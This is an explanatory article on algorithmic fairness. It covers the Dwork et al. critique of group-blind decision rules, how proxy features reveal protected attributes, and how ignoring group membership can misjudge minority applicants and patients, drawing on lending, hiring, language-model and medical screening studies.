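# Fairness Through Unawareness and Individual Fairness: The Dwork et al. Critique of Group-Blind Decision Rules

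## Group-blind rules and the paper that criticised them

Algorithmic fairness is the part of computer science that studies rules for making decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a university place, a job interview or early release from prison. Researchers ask when such a rule is unfair to someone because of race, sex or a similar characteristic, and how to build rules that are not. The most obvious safeguard is to leave the characteristic out of the rule. For example, a bank might delete the race column from its loan records, train a scoring model on the remaining columns (income, savings, postcode, repayment history) and declare the model fair because race does not enter the calculation. This raises the question of whether deleting the column is enough to make the model fair.

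In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) argued that ignoring group membership is not enough to make a decision rule fair. They proposed instead that people who are alike for the purpose of the decision should have similar chances of each outcome.

### The basic terms

A classifier is a rule that uses a description of a person to assign them to one of a fixed set of outcomes. The bank's model is a classifier with the outcomes "approve" and "refuse". The items in the description are called features, and X stands for all of them together. Ŷ stands for the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for approval. Y stands for whether the applicant will repay, which the bank would like to know in advance.

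A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic on which the decision should not wrongly depend. For the bank, it is race. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022), a paper on formal definitions of fairness and the ethical debate around them, gives religious affiliation, age and sexual orientation as further examples, which many countries protect by law. The mathematics does not determine which attributes to protect. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes them as given in each problem, whichever definition of fairness is used.

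A rule is group-blind if A is not among its inputs. The bank's model is group-blind because it computes Ŷ from X alone, whereas a model that required a score of 620 from white applicants and 600 from Black applicants would not be. Fairness through unawareness is the further claim that being group-blind makes a rule fair. Anyone with access to a rule can check whether it is group-blind, but whether that makes it fair is disputed. In Kusner and colleagues' formal definition of fairness through unawareness, an algorithm is fair so long as protected attributes are "not explicitly used in the decision-making process", and much of the criticism concerns the word "explicitly".

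Definitions of unawareness differ slightly over when the sensitive attribute must be absent. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes unawareness as ignoring sensitive attributes while training the model, whereas Kusner and colleagues refer to ignoring them when making the decision. The difference matters in practice. For example, a bank could consult race during development to check whether its model makes more mistakes about one group, and still use a group-blind rule to make decisions.

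Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, concerns results. It holds when every group receives each outcome at the same rate, which for a yes-or-no decision and two groups means

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

If the bank approves 60 per cent of its white applicants, parity requires it to approve 60 per cent of its Black applicants too. Deleting the race column does not guarantee this. For example, if a group-blind model approves 360 of 600 white applicants and 160 of 400 Black applicants, the approval rates are 60 and 40 per cent.

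Counting also requires data on race. A bank that has deleted its race column and has no other record of race cannot calculate the two rates, so it cannot tell whether it has a gap. Cynthia Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan made the related point in the *Stanford Law Review* that privacy measures restricting data about race or gender can make it harder to find classifications that track race or gender. Hardt quotes the passage in talk slides titled *Fairness through Awareness*.

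### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law has two terms for the same contrast between inputs and results. Disparate treatment means using the protected attribute to decide, while disparate impact means that results fall unequally on the groups even though the rule does not use the attribute. According to *On the Direction of Discrimination* (2018), disparate treatment occurs in a trained model when the sensitive attribute is an input, and disparate impact occurs when the model omits it but correlated variables, such as income or education level, carry its influence into the predictions.

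The imaginary bank has avoided disparate treatment but produced a disparate impact. How large a gap must be to count is partly a matter of convention. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) reports one formula, from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), that follows the "80 per cent rule" of the legal literature. Under this formula, there is a disparate impact if the disadvantaged group's approval rate is at most 0.8 times the other group's. The bank's ratio is 40/60, or about 0.67, so its decisions have a disparate impact by this standard.

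The bank could also remove the disparate impact through disparate treatment, by lowering the cut-off score for Black applicants until the approval rates matched. Neither condition implies the other, and a promise to be group-blind concerns only treatment. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, use this distinction to classify the field's definitions of fairness, grouping unawareness with treatment and statistical parity with impact.

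In practice, people use both terms more loosely. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that disparate treatment also covers intentional discrimination. A lender who drops race from the model and then picks postcodes to keep Black applicants away has a group-blind rule on paper, but it would be odd to say that the lender treats everyone alike. People sometimes use "disparate impact" to mean the ratio of approval rates, and sometimes to mean any inequality of outcome that arises when the rule doesn't use the protected attribute.

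An unequal result also does not prove that something is wrong. *The Long Arc of Fairness* gives the example of a job that requires an engineering degree. In many countries men are more likely than women to hold one, so the requirement will produce unequal hiring rates, but an employer who needs an engineer may have good reason to insist on it. The bank's figures of 60 and 40 per cent need an explanation, and some explanations would be innocent.

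### From "blindness" to "unawareness"

The idea behind group-blind rules began outside machine learning. *The Long Arc of Fairness* connects it with colour blindness, the principle that race should not matter and that people should use racial categories as little as possible.

Computer scientists doubted group-blind rules before the 2012 paper. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied classification rules that discriminate, and described removing all discriminatory attributes as a naive approach, "not enough when other background knowledge is available". Redlining, the refusal of services to whole neighbourhoods, shows why. A rule that rejects applicants from a certain district looks safe because it mentions no ethnic group, but anyone who knows that most residents of the district belong to one group can see that the rule works largely against that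 group. Pedreschi and colleagues proved a formal result that links discriminatory rules to apparently safe ones through such background knowledge, and tested their approach on a set of German credit records.

Dwork and colleagues called the group-blind approach "fairness through blindness". Hardt described it in his slides as the "first attempt" at fairness, with the slogan "We don't even look at 'race'!"

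The word "unawareness" came later, and its origin is less clear than the citations suggest. The earliest easily documented use is in the paper by Hardt and colleagues on equality of opportunity, dated 11 October 2016, which puts "fairness through unawareness" in quotation marks without giving a source. The quotation marks may mean that the phrase was already in use, so there may well be an earlier example in print. Moritz Hardt was also an author of the 2012 paper, and "unawareness" seems to be a play on its title, though this is a guess.

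Kusner and colleagues then gave the phrase a formal definition and the abbreviation FTU, citing *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, a paper by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues for a 2016 symposium on machine learning and the law. That paper does not use the word "unawareness". Grgić-Hlača and colleagues wanted to judge a decision by its process, and they measured the fairness of a process by the share of people who consider all its inputs fair to use. They asked 100 American workers on an online platform about inputs for predicting whether an offender would reoffend, and 21 per cent considered race fair to use. The citation therefore makes sense as credit for the approach of leaving out certain inputs, but not for the name.

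The names "blindness" and "unawareness" both seem to have come from critics. Dwork and colleagues brought up blindness in order to reject it, and Hardt and colleagues dismissed unawareness in the sentence that introduced it. Kusner and colleagues write that the approach was "initially proposed as a baseline", meaning a simple standard for judging better methods. There is probably no founding defence of fairness through unawareness under that name. Most of the arguments for group-blind rules developed in law and ordinary moral thinking.

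*Machine learning fairness notions* lists "anti-classification" and "treatment parity" as synonyms for fairness through unawareness. The term "unawareness" is still in use. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) use it for the removal of protected attributes, an approach they call ineffective.

### The 2012 paper and its two complaints

Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*. They circulated it in 2011 and published it in 2012 in the proceedings of the Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference. Dwork also co-invented differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics without exposing the people in the data, and the fairness paper borrows some of its tools.

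Dwork and her co-authors had online advertising in mind, and the case in Hardt's slides resembles the imaginary bank. In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Capital One, a credit card company, was using information from a tracking network to personalise the offers it showed visitors to its website. The worry was that this could steer members of minorities towards higher rates. In the paper's model, the network classifies each visitor and passes the result to a vendor, who decides what to offer. The model assumes that nobody can audit or trust the vendor, so any guarantee of fairness has to come from the classification step.

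Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent discrimination based on group membership while keeping the classifier useful to the vendor who pays for it. Their framework combines a similarity metric, a function d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the task, with an algorithm that does as well as possible for the vendor while treating similar people similarly (the Lipschitz condition). They added a variant for affirmative action, which guarantees statistical parity and, within that limit, treats similar people as similarly as possible.

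Dwork et al. make two separate objections to blindness. The first is that deleting a group attribute does little if the remaining data encode it redundantly, because a rule can still discriminate using those data. Hardt gives the example of a visitor to a website called *The Art of Manliness*, whom an advertiser can infer to be male with 90 per cent confidence.

The other complaint is that a rule that ignores group membership can misjudge a group's members, because the same item on an application may mean different things in different groups. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the most talented in the rest of the population go into finance. An organisation that is unaware of this and looks for talent among people with an economics background will arguably pick the wrong members of the minority. This error doesn't depend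 on ill will or on a hidden signal of group membership.

One of these complaints can hold without the other. If no feature carried any information about the group, a rule could not discriminate through substitutes for it, but the organisation would still choose the wrong people because it could not tell what an economics degree meant for each person. If the features reveal the group almost perfectly, a flexible enough model with enough data might learn the difference between the two cultures by itself. That would weaken the complaint about misjudgement where the complaint about hidden information is most serious. A defender of group-blind rules therefore has to answer both complaints, and answering one may make the other harder to answer.

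Most later authors repeat only half of this critique. Hardt and colleagues reject unawareness because of redundant encodings. Kilbertus cites correlations between sensitive attributes and other features, with first names as the example, and Ceccon and colleagues say that unawareness fails "precisely for this reason". These explanations are correct but incomplete. A reader who knew the critique only from such summaries might conclude that blindness would work if one could remove every feature that reveals the sensitive attribute, and the example of the talented students is evidence against that.

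In the paper's title, "awareness" means knowing who is similar to whom, which demands more than using race as an input. According to an abstract of the work on the website of Princeton's computer science department, also titled *Fairness Through Awareness*, treating similar people similarly "requires understanding of sub cultures of the population". Hardt explains the word as an understanding of both the classification task and the protected groups. The similarity metric is meant to capture that knowledge. A bank whose model subtracted ten points from every Black applicant's score would be using race without awareness in this sense. The metric can also draw on information that the classifier never receives, so the people who judge whether a rule is fair may need to know about race even when the rule does not use it.

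## How other features reveal the group

A bank that deletes its race column usually still holds proxies, which are features that carry information about race, such as postcode, first name and shopping history. Redundant encoding, the first objection to group-blind rules, can come from one strong proxy or from many weak ones that a model combines.

### How training rebuilds a deleted attribute

A decision rule can reconstruct group membership from other features even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a bank lends to two racial groups of equal size, and in its records 90 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second repaid. Sixty per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second shop at a certain chain of stores, and within each group shoppers repay at the same rate as non-shoppers. Once you know someone's race, knowing whether they shop there does not help predict repayment.

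The shopping feature therefore does not improve the predictions of a model trained with the race column. When that column is removed, the feature slightly predicts repayment, but only because it predicts race. Of the people who shop at the chain, 60 per cent belong to the first group and 40 per cent to the second, so 86 per cent of them repaid, compared with 84 per cent of the people who shop elsewhere. Training for accuracy will then give the feature some weight.

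*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), a survey of rival definitions, connects this mechanism with omitted variable bias in econometrics. The connection suggests a test in which an auditor trains one model with the protected attribute and one without it, then compares how heavily each relies on the suspected proxy. If the reliance drops when the attribute is available, the feature was standing in for it. The test can mislead because some training methods split the weight between two equally useful features, so whichever one the auditor starts with will look like a proxy for the other.

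In the extreme case, the remaining features determine race exactly, so that A = g(X) for some function g. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) recount an argument by Lipton and colleagues about this case in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*. Any rule f(X, A) that uses race gives the same decisions as the rule f(X, g(X)), which takes only X as input. A flexible enough model can learn the second rule, so the bank could become group-blind without changing any decisions.

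All this applies only if race would improve the predictions. If the two groups repaid at the same rate among applicants with the same other features, reconstructing race would not make the predictions more accurate. Deleting race achieves least in the cases people worry about, where the groups differ in the training records, either because their circumstances differ or because the records are biased.

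### How weak clues add up

The shopping feature predicts race poorly. Someone who guesses "first group" for every shopper and "second group" for everyone else will be right 60 per cent of the time. But the bank may hold many features like it.

Suppose there are n yes-or-no features, each present in 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, and independent of one another within each group. By Bayes' rule, each feature that is present multiplies the odds that the person belongs to the first group by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each absent feature divides them by 1.5. The groups are the same size, so the odds start at 1, and for someone with k of the n features they end at

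1.5^(2k − n).

The best guess is the first group if more than half the features are present, the second if fewer than half are, and a coin toss if exactly half are. This guess is right about 73 per cent of the time with ten features, 92 per cent with fifty, and 98 per cent with a hundred. If someone has 60 of the hundred features, the odds are more than 3,000 to 1 that they belong to the first group.

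A well-trained model with a hundred such features would predict a repayment rate of about 90 per cent for that person, and about 80 per cent for someone with 40 of them. These are the average rates for the two racial groups. The model reproduces them without a race column, using features that are unrelated to repayment within either group.

Removing the obvious proxies does not solve this problem, because the example contains none. Each feature has a correlation of only 0.2 with race, so a bank that deleted every feature with a correlation above 0.3 would delete nothing. Even if the bank deleted half the features at random, it could still identify the group 92 per cent of the time.

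Real features overlap, unlike the independent ones in the example. Ten features that all reflect living in the same district reveal little more than one, so real accuracy will usually climb more slowly than in the example. However, two features can together reveal what neither reveals alone. In Tschantz's example, the language someone speaks at home becomes a much stronger sign of being an immigrant once you know which country the home is in. A check that looks at one feature at a time would miss this.

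### Redlining and the "Catalog of Evils"

An appendix to *Fairness Through Awareness*, headed "Catalog of Evils", lists practices that the authors wanted their definition of fairness to prevent. The first is blatant discrimination, in which a business tests for membership of a group and treats the members worse. In redundant encoding, the business instead uses a different test that is equivalent in practice.

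Dwork and colleagues give the example of sexual orientation on Facebook. They write that deleting the fields for a user's sex and for the sex they are interested in "almost surely does not hide homosexuality". They cite the "Gaydar" study by Jernigan and Mistree (2009), which they call somewhat informal. The study used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to find a threshold for predicting whether he was interested in men. This information is in other people's profiles, where he cannot delete it.

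Dwork and colleagues list redlining in their catalogue as a well-known form of redundant encoding, with the neighbourhood used in place of race. In the definition they borrow from the *Encyclopedia of Chicago*, neighbourhoods are usually refused financial services because their residents are people of colour or poor.

Another entry extends redlining to any segment of the population in which the group is over-represented, even if the group is a minority there. Suppose 2,000 of a bank's 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the bank stops lending to a segment of 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom belong to that minority. The decision shuts out 15 per cent of the minority and just under 9 per cent of everyone else, but it may not look like discrimination because most of the people the bank turns away are from the majority.

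These entries mix deliberate and unintended conduct. The definition of redlining includes a reason for the refusals, but the entry on segments does not. Dwork and colleagues call redundant encoding a "successful attack" on blindness, which suggests an attacker, but they add that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect without anyone recognising it. They also warn that the user, the advertising network and the advertiser may all be unaware of such an encoding.

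The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, whose work Tschantz discusses, distinguish intentional from unintentional proxy discrimination. In the intentional kind, which they consider disparate treatment, the decision-maker finds a feature that predicts the group and makes sure the model uses it. In the unintentional kind, which they consider a form of disparate impact, an ordinary algorithm picks up the feature because it improves accuracy. A heavily weighted feature that doesn't help predict the outcome would be a sign of intent, since ordinary training selects features that improve accuracy. But intent can be present without this sign. A lender who wants to exclude a group, and knows of a proxy that also predicts repayment, can let the algorithm select it and end up with the same model as a competitor with no such intent.

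### Recovering attributes from tables of data

Recent experiments suggest that weak clues can add up in real data, though how far depends on the method. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, studied self-organising maps, which arrange records on a grid so that similar ones lie close together. These maps are unsupervised, meaning they are not trained to predict age or any other outcome. The researchers withheld age from American census records and deleted every column whose correlation with age was above 0.3, much like the bank in the example. Among the 25 columns left, the strongest correlation with age was 0.27. One axis of the resulting map had a rank correlation of 0.83 with age, where 1 would mean that it ordered everyone exactly by age. The same procedure gave 0.69 for income and 0.43 for capital gains.

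Bingham and colleagues also used 22 survey questions on ethics and morals from five countries and found correlations with age from 0.52 to 0.85. To show why this matters for fairness, they prove that if an axis has correlation r with membership of one of two equal-sized groups, the groups' averages on it are 2r standard deviations apart. A correlation of 0.8 therefore means a gap of 1.6 standard deviations, which may carry over into anything built on the map.

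Five other common methods recovered much less. None exceeded 0.44, even when a regression could combine all the coordinates a method produced. In the Canadian survey, the strongest single question had a correlation of 0.35 with age, and pooling the questions with these methods added little, probably because the questions overlapped. The experiments covered only attributes with a natural order, so they did not test race or sex.

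Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, approaches the matter from the side of a business that has to decide which features to keep. Sharma works at Upstart, an online lender, and proposes a test of "proxy capacity", the extent to which someone could recreate the protected attribute from a feature. The test finds the value, or range of values, at which the group's share is highest, and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold

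T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is the strength of evidence required, measured as how many times more common the value must be among group members than among everyone else. With π = 0.2 and B = 19, the threshold is about 0.83. A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally, because a required share of 95 per cent corresponds to B = 19 for a group that is half the population, but to about B = 614 for a group that is 3 per cent of it.

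Sharma looks for the most revealing value of a feature because rare values have little effect on an average. In one simulation, only 1 per cent of records had a certain feature, and about 92 per cent of the people with it belonged to the group, yet its correlation with the group was only 0.19. In a standard set of census data, a measure based on averages ranked "born in the United States" above "born in China", "India" or "Vietnam" as a sign that someone was in the category "Asian-Pacific Islander".

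Features flagged as proxies can still be useful for prediction. In Californian data, about 29 per cent of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the census category "some other race", which made up about 12 per cent of the sample. Education therefore counts as a proxy at the lenient setting B = 3, although it is obviously related to income, which the model was predicting. Removing education lowered the chance that the model would rank a random high earner above a random low earner from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma instead adjusts the values of such features. At the stronger settings of one version of the method, this kept between 51 and 89 per cent of the accuracy that removing them would lose.

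However, the test checks one feature at a time. Each of the hundred features in the worked example is 1.5 times as common in one group as in the other, so all of them would pass even at B = 3.

### Names, hobbies and dialect in language models

Large language models take text as input, so there may be no race column to delete. The nearest equivalent is to remove names and other explicit identifiers, and several recent studies have examined what remains.

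Names reveal a lot about race. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave six models the names and counties of 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers from four racial categories. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the self-reported race of 83.8 per cent of the Florida voters. The standard statistical method, which combines surname and location and which lenders use when they have to estimate race for an audit, was correct for 68.2 per cent. The difference was largest for Black voters, of whom the model identified 82 per cent and the standard method 49 per cent. Removing first names lowered the accuracy of another model, GPT-4o, by 8.7 percentage points, while removing the county lowered it by 0.6.

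The same information can be a stronger proxy in one place than in another. In land records from the Indian state of Bihar, where many surnames indicate caste, Gemini identified 97 per cent of the Scheduled Caste owners (members of historically oppressed castes). Among village heads in Rajasthan, whose names lack consistent caste markers, it identified 48 per cent of those from Scheduled Castes.

Deleting names from résumés is a sensible start, but other details can still reveal an applicant's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 neutral résumés suited to jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that signalled four ethnicities and two genders through details other than names, such as languages, hobbies, volunteering and extracurricular activities. The 18 models they tested inferred ethnicity and gender accurately, and tended to prefer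 résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking a model to explain its choices sometimes made the bias worse.

Dialect can also reveal the group. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked models to associate character traits with pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American English. The models showed bias even without dialect labels, and the bias could be stronger when the tweets appeared side by side. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended this kind of test to judgments about housing and found bias against Nigerian varieties of English as well.

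How a model responds to explicit mentions of race can be a bad guide to how it responds to indirect cues such as dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues had earlier found that models described African Americans relatively favourably when the text named their race, but judged them negatively when only dialect implied it. A developer who tested only explicit mentions could miss this bias.

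### Whether the model uses what it could infer

A feature can predict the group without the model using it for that purpose. For example, a bank might hold a thousand features that reveal an applicant's group but have a model that uses none of them.

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, designed a test for this. For each decision, they calculate Shapley values, which divide a prediction into the contributions of the individual features. They then train a second model, the "Equal Treatment Inspector", to predict the person's group from those contributions alone. The first model passes if the inspector does no better than chance.

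In one simulation, one of three features was correlated with the group, but the outcome depended only on the other two. An inspector using the raw features raised a false alarm, while one using the contributions stayed close to chance because the model gave the correlated feature almost no weight. The test can also find differences that don't show up in approval rates. Suppose a model adds two scores, and one group does well on the first and badly on the second while the other group does the reverse. The groups may have identical totals even though their contributions differ. On American census data, the inspector identified education as a major source of unequal treatment in income predictions and hours worked as a minor one.

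In the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026), one of the inspector's designers, says that if the inspector can guess people's group better than chance, this proves that the model treats groups differently. This seems too strong. In a simple linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the person's distance from the average. So any feature that the model uses and that is distributed differently in the two groups will help the inspector guess the group. An employer who requires an engineering degree for an engineering job would fail the test if more men than women held one.

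Interventions inside a model give better evidence that it uses group membership itself. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment with anonymised résumés that mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a predominantly White one, such as Georgetown. The language models' decisions showed racial bias. The researchers had used separate, artificial data to find directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race, and the bias fell significantly when they removed those directions. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, but if the models had been responding only to prestige, removing the directions for race should have made little difference.

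An earlier result shows that equal outcomes don't rule out this kind of use. Lohaus and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on photographs of celebrities, using 72 pairings of a trait to predict, such as smiling, and a protected trait, such as being male. For each pairing, they applied twelve levels of pressure towards statistical parity and tested how well a simple classifier could read the protected trait from the network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairings, more pressure tended to make the protected trait easier to read, and in one case accuracy reached 98 per cent. The networks did not receive the protected trait as an input when making decisions. They appear to have achieved parity by distinguishing the groups and adjusting their decisions accordingly, which Lohaus and colleagues regard as disparate treatment.

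A model that can infer a person's group can favour either group. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent pairs of résumés with Black-coded and White-coded names to fourteen language models, using 24,024 paired job postings for each model. One model favoured the White-coded names. Later generations favoured the Black-coded names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

Deleting the attribute can still have some effect when proxies remain. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, compared models with and without protected attributes on several datasets and found that the blind models could have smaller gaps between groups at almost the same accuracy. Redundant encoding makes it possible to reconstruct the attribute fully from other features, but training does not always produce a model that does this.

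### Rival definitions of proxy discrimination

People who condemn proxy discrimination often mean different things by it. Tschantz breaks the definitions down into elements, which can be applied to three cases. The first, Tschantz's own example, is a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test. The gene variant is associated with race, but the model uses it because it causes the disease. The second is a lender who avoids certain postcodes to keep out Black applicants, and the third is the bank whose model has learned from a hundred shopping habits.

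| Element | Genetic test | Deliberate redlining | Shopping habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity: the features predict the group | Yes | Yes | Yes, together |
| Use: the features affect the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impact: decisions differ between groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity-induced use: the model uses the features because they predict the group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intention: someone means to affect the group | No | Yes | No |

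The statistical elements in the first three rows do not distinguish the genetic test from redlining. This counts against using them alone as a definition, since few people would call the genetic test discrimination. Adding intention excludes the genetic test, but also excludes the bank. Capacity-induced use seems to separate the cases correctly, but it is the hardest element to establish because it concerns why a model uses a feature. Tschantz says there is no obvious way to remove a dataset's capacity to reveal a group and then check whether the use stops. Other definitions are causal and depend on whether setting the proxy to a different value would change the prediction.

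Even a feature's capacity to serve as a proxy depends on which population the auditor chooses. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. Since almost any interesting feature correlates with race in some population, a ban on proxies in the broadest sense would prohibit almost all classification. Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" is a useful name for a cluster of concerns but, on its own, a poor criterion for deciding which features to forbid.

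There is wide agreement that using a proxy out of hostility to a group is wrong. The shopping case is harder, and the answer depends on why using race is banned. If the ban is meant to prevent certain outcomes, as Prince and Schwarcz hold for some laws, an unintended proxy that produces the same outcomes defeats its purpose. If the ban is meant to stop people from doing indirectly what they may not do directly, the answer depends on whether the model uses the feature as a substitute for race. Alexander and Cole, also cited by Tschantz, think open discrimination is harmful partly because it reinforces negative attitudes towards the group. An unnoticed proxy cannot do that, so they hesitate to condemn it until someone discovers it.

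American disparate impact law may offer limited help, because an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity, and a model trained to predict job performance will almost automatically be related to the job. Westreich and Grimmelmann, two legal scholars cited in Tschantz's survey, argue for a stricter rule: once a disparate impact comes to light, the employer should have to show that the model's scores explain job performance rather than merely correlate with it.

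## How ignoring the group misjudges its members

The second objection in *Fairness Through Awareness* is that a group-blind rule misjudges a group's members. This objection would still apply if a bank removed every proxy for group membership. Adding numbers to the example of the talented students shows how the misjudgement happens.

### Talent and choice of subject

Suppose the majority has 1,000 people, of whom 200 study finance, and 160 of those 200 are highly talented. The minority has 100 people and steers its most able students towards engineering, so only 4 of its 20 finance students are highly talented. Suppose also that the pattern is reversed in engineering.

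| Group | Finance graduates | Highly talented | Engineering graduates | Highly talented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (1,000 people) | 200 | 160 | 200 | 40 |
| Minority (100 people) | 20 | 4 | 20 | 16 |

A firm that hires every finance graduate follows a group-blind rule. The rule selects 20 per cent of each group, so it also satisfies statistical parity. Finance is equally popular in both groups, so it is not a proxy for membership. Yet 80 per cent of the firm's majority hires are highly talented, compared with 20 per cent of its minority hires. The firm also turns away 16 highly talented minority engineers.

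More data of the same kind would not help. If a model has only the subject to go on, the best it can do is estimate the average for everyone who studied that subject:

Pr(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σₐ Pr(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) · Pr(A = a | X = x).

Here Y = 1 means "highly talented". The group-blind estimate for people with feature x is an average of the groups' true rates, weighted by each group's share of those people, so a smaller minority has less effect on it. For finance graduates the estimate is 164/220, or about 75 per cent, which is close to the majority's true rate of 80 per cent but far from the minority's 20 per cent. Minority engineers get an estimate of about 25 per cent, although their true rate is 80 per cent.

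If the firm hired the majority's finance graduates and the minority's engineers, 176 of its 220 hires would be highly talented instead of 164. The loss is modest enough that the firm might never notice it, but the minority's talented engineers lose every chance of a job there.

Dwork and colleagues use this as one of three examples against statistical parity, and add that blindness can produce the same poor result. In another example, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later. The firm that hires all finance graduates would have much the same record by accident, and a manager who read it might conclude that minority hires are weaker.

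### What experience and family history mean

Ignoring the group can matter even when a feature's meaning doesn't reverse between groups. In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, a demonstration for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and O'Callaghan invented a set of job applicants with two features, experience and gender. About 66 per cent of the applicants were men. They trained a model to predict which applicants the company had hired in the past. With both features, the model was right about 77 per cent of the time, and women made up 27 per cent of the people it selected. Without gender, its accuracy fell to 74 per cent and the women's share to 17 per cent.

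In this data, many suitable women had less experience than equally suitable men. The original model had given being male a negative weight, which offset men's greater average experience. Suppose a woman with five years' experience is as suitable as a man with seven. A model with access to gender can give them the same score, but a model that uses only experience will rank the man higher. An insurer makes a similar mistake if it treats a red car as a sign of risky driving when one racial group just prefers red cars.

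The demonstration shows that deleting gender can hurt women, but because the data are synthetic, it doesn't show how often this happens. Reid and O'Callaghan acknowledge that the effect varies and that deletion sometimes makes outcomes more equal. Experience predicted gender with 66 per cent accuracy, so the complaint about hidden information applies here too.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69 per cent of them Black. A family history of the disease normally indicates higher risk. A smaller share of Black than white participants reported one (5.9 against 8.4 per cent), and a larger share said they didn't know, although Black participants developed the cancer at a slightly higher rate. Having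 no recorded family history is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient, whose relatives' illnesses may be missing from the record.

Zink and colleagues compared an algorithm that ignored race with one that allowed family history to count differently by race. In the blind algorithm, a reported family history raised the predicted odds of cancer by 26 per cent for everyone. In the other, it raised them by 80 per cent for white participants and by only 2 per cent for Black participants. The blind algorithm underestimated Black participants' risk. They made up 66 per cent of the half of the sample it ranked as most at risk, compared with 74 per cent when race was included. Including race improved the overall ranking of people by risk only slightly, and better family history records would be a more satisfying remedy than using race to correct for poor ones.

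### What blindness costs patients

Excluding race can also lead to worse decisions for the majority. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue that popular fairness constraints, including blindness, often harm the people they are meant to protect. Their main example is screening for type 2 diabetes. Screening takes time and money, and is typically expected to benefit only patients whose risk is above 1.5 per cent. The researchers used survey data on about 18,000 American adults to estimate risk from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity.

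The blind model underestimated the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated that of white patients. It gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15 per cent, when the true rate for Asian patients with that score is close to 2 per cent. It gave a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5 a risk of 1.9 per cent, when the true figure is 1.3 per cent. The first patient would miss a useful test, and the second would have one that was not worth the trouble. Such errors would give nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients and about 9 per cent of white patients the wrong recommendation.

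Chohlas-Wood and colleagues treat calibration, the requirement that a given score mean the same actual risk in every group, as a principle of fairness in itself. On this view, the blind model is unfair because it treats people with equal risks differently. They accept that there may be good reasons to omit race, such as avoiding the idea that racial differences in health are fixed by biology, but hold that omitting it leads to poorer care for patients in every group.

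*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023), by a team that includes two of the same researchers, puts a value on these mistakes. It assumes that detecting a case is worth 70 times the cost of a screening. If a screening costs $100, the Asian patient with a 2 per cent risk loses 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 of that cost, or $40, by not being screened. The white patient loses about $9 by being screened. Most people lose nothing, because race changes the recommendation only for those near the threshold. By this paper's slightly different count, 84 per cent of Asian, 93 per cent of white, 96 per cent of Hispanic and 97 per cent of Black patients get the same recommendation either way. The average gain from including race was about $1.50 per person. It was nearly $8 for Asian patients and close to zero for Black and Hispanic patients, so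 the claim that every group suffers is true, but the average harm to those two groups is very small.

Coots and colleagues expect the same pattern wherever the threshold is the point at which a decision's benefits and drawbacks balance for the patient. They exclude cases where resources are scarce. If the health system could screen only the riskiest half of Americans, the benefit of including race would be about ten times larger for minorities. Loans and jobs seem closer to the scarce case. An applicant at a bank's cut-off score still wants the loan, even though the bank may be almost indifferent between approving and refusing it.

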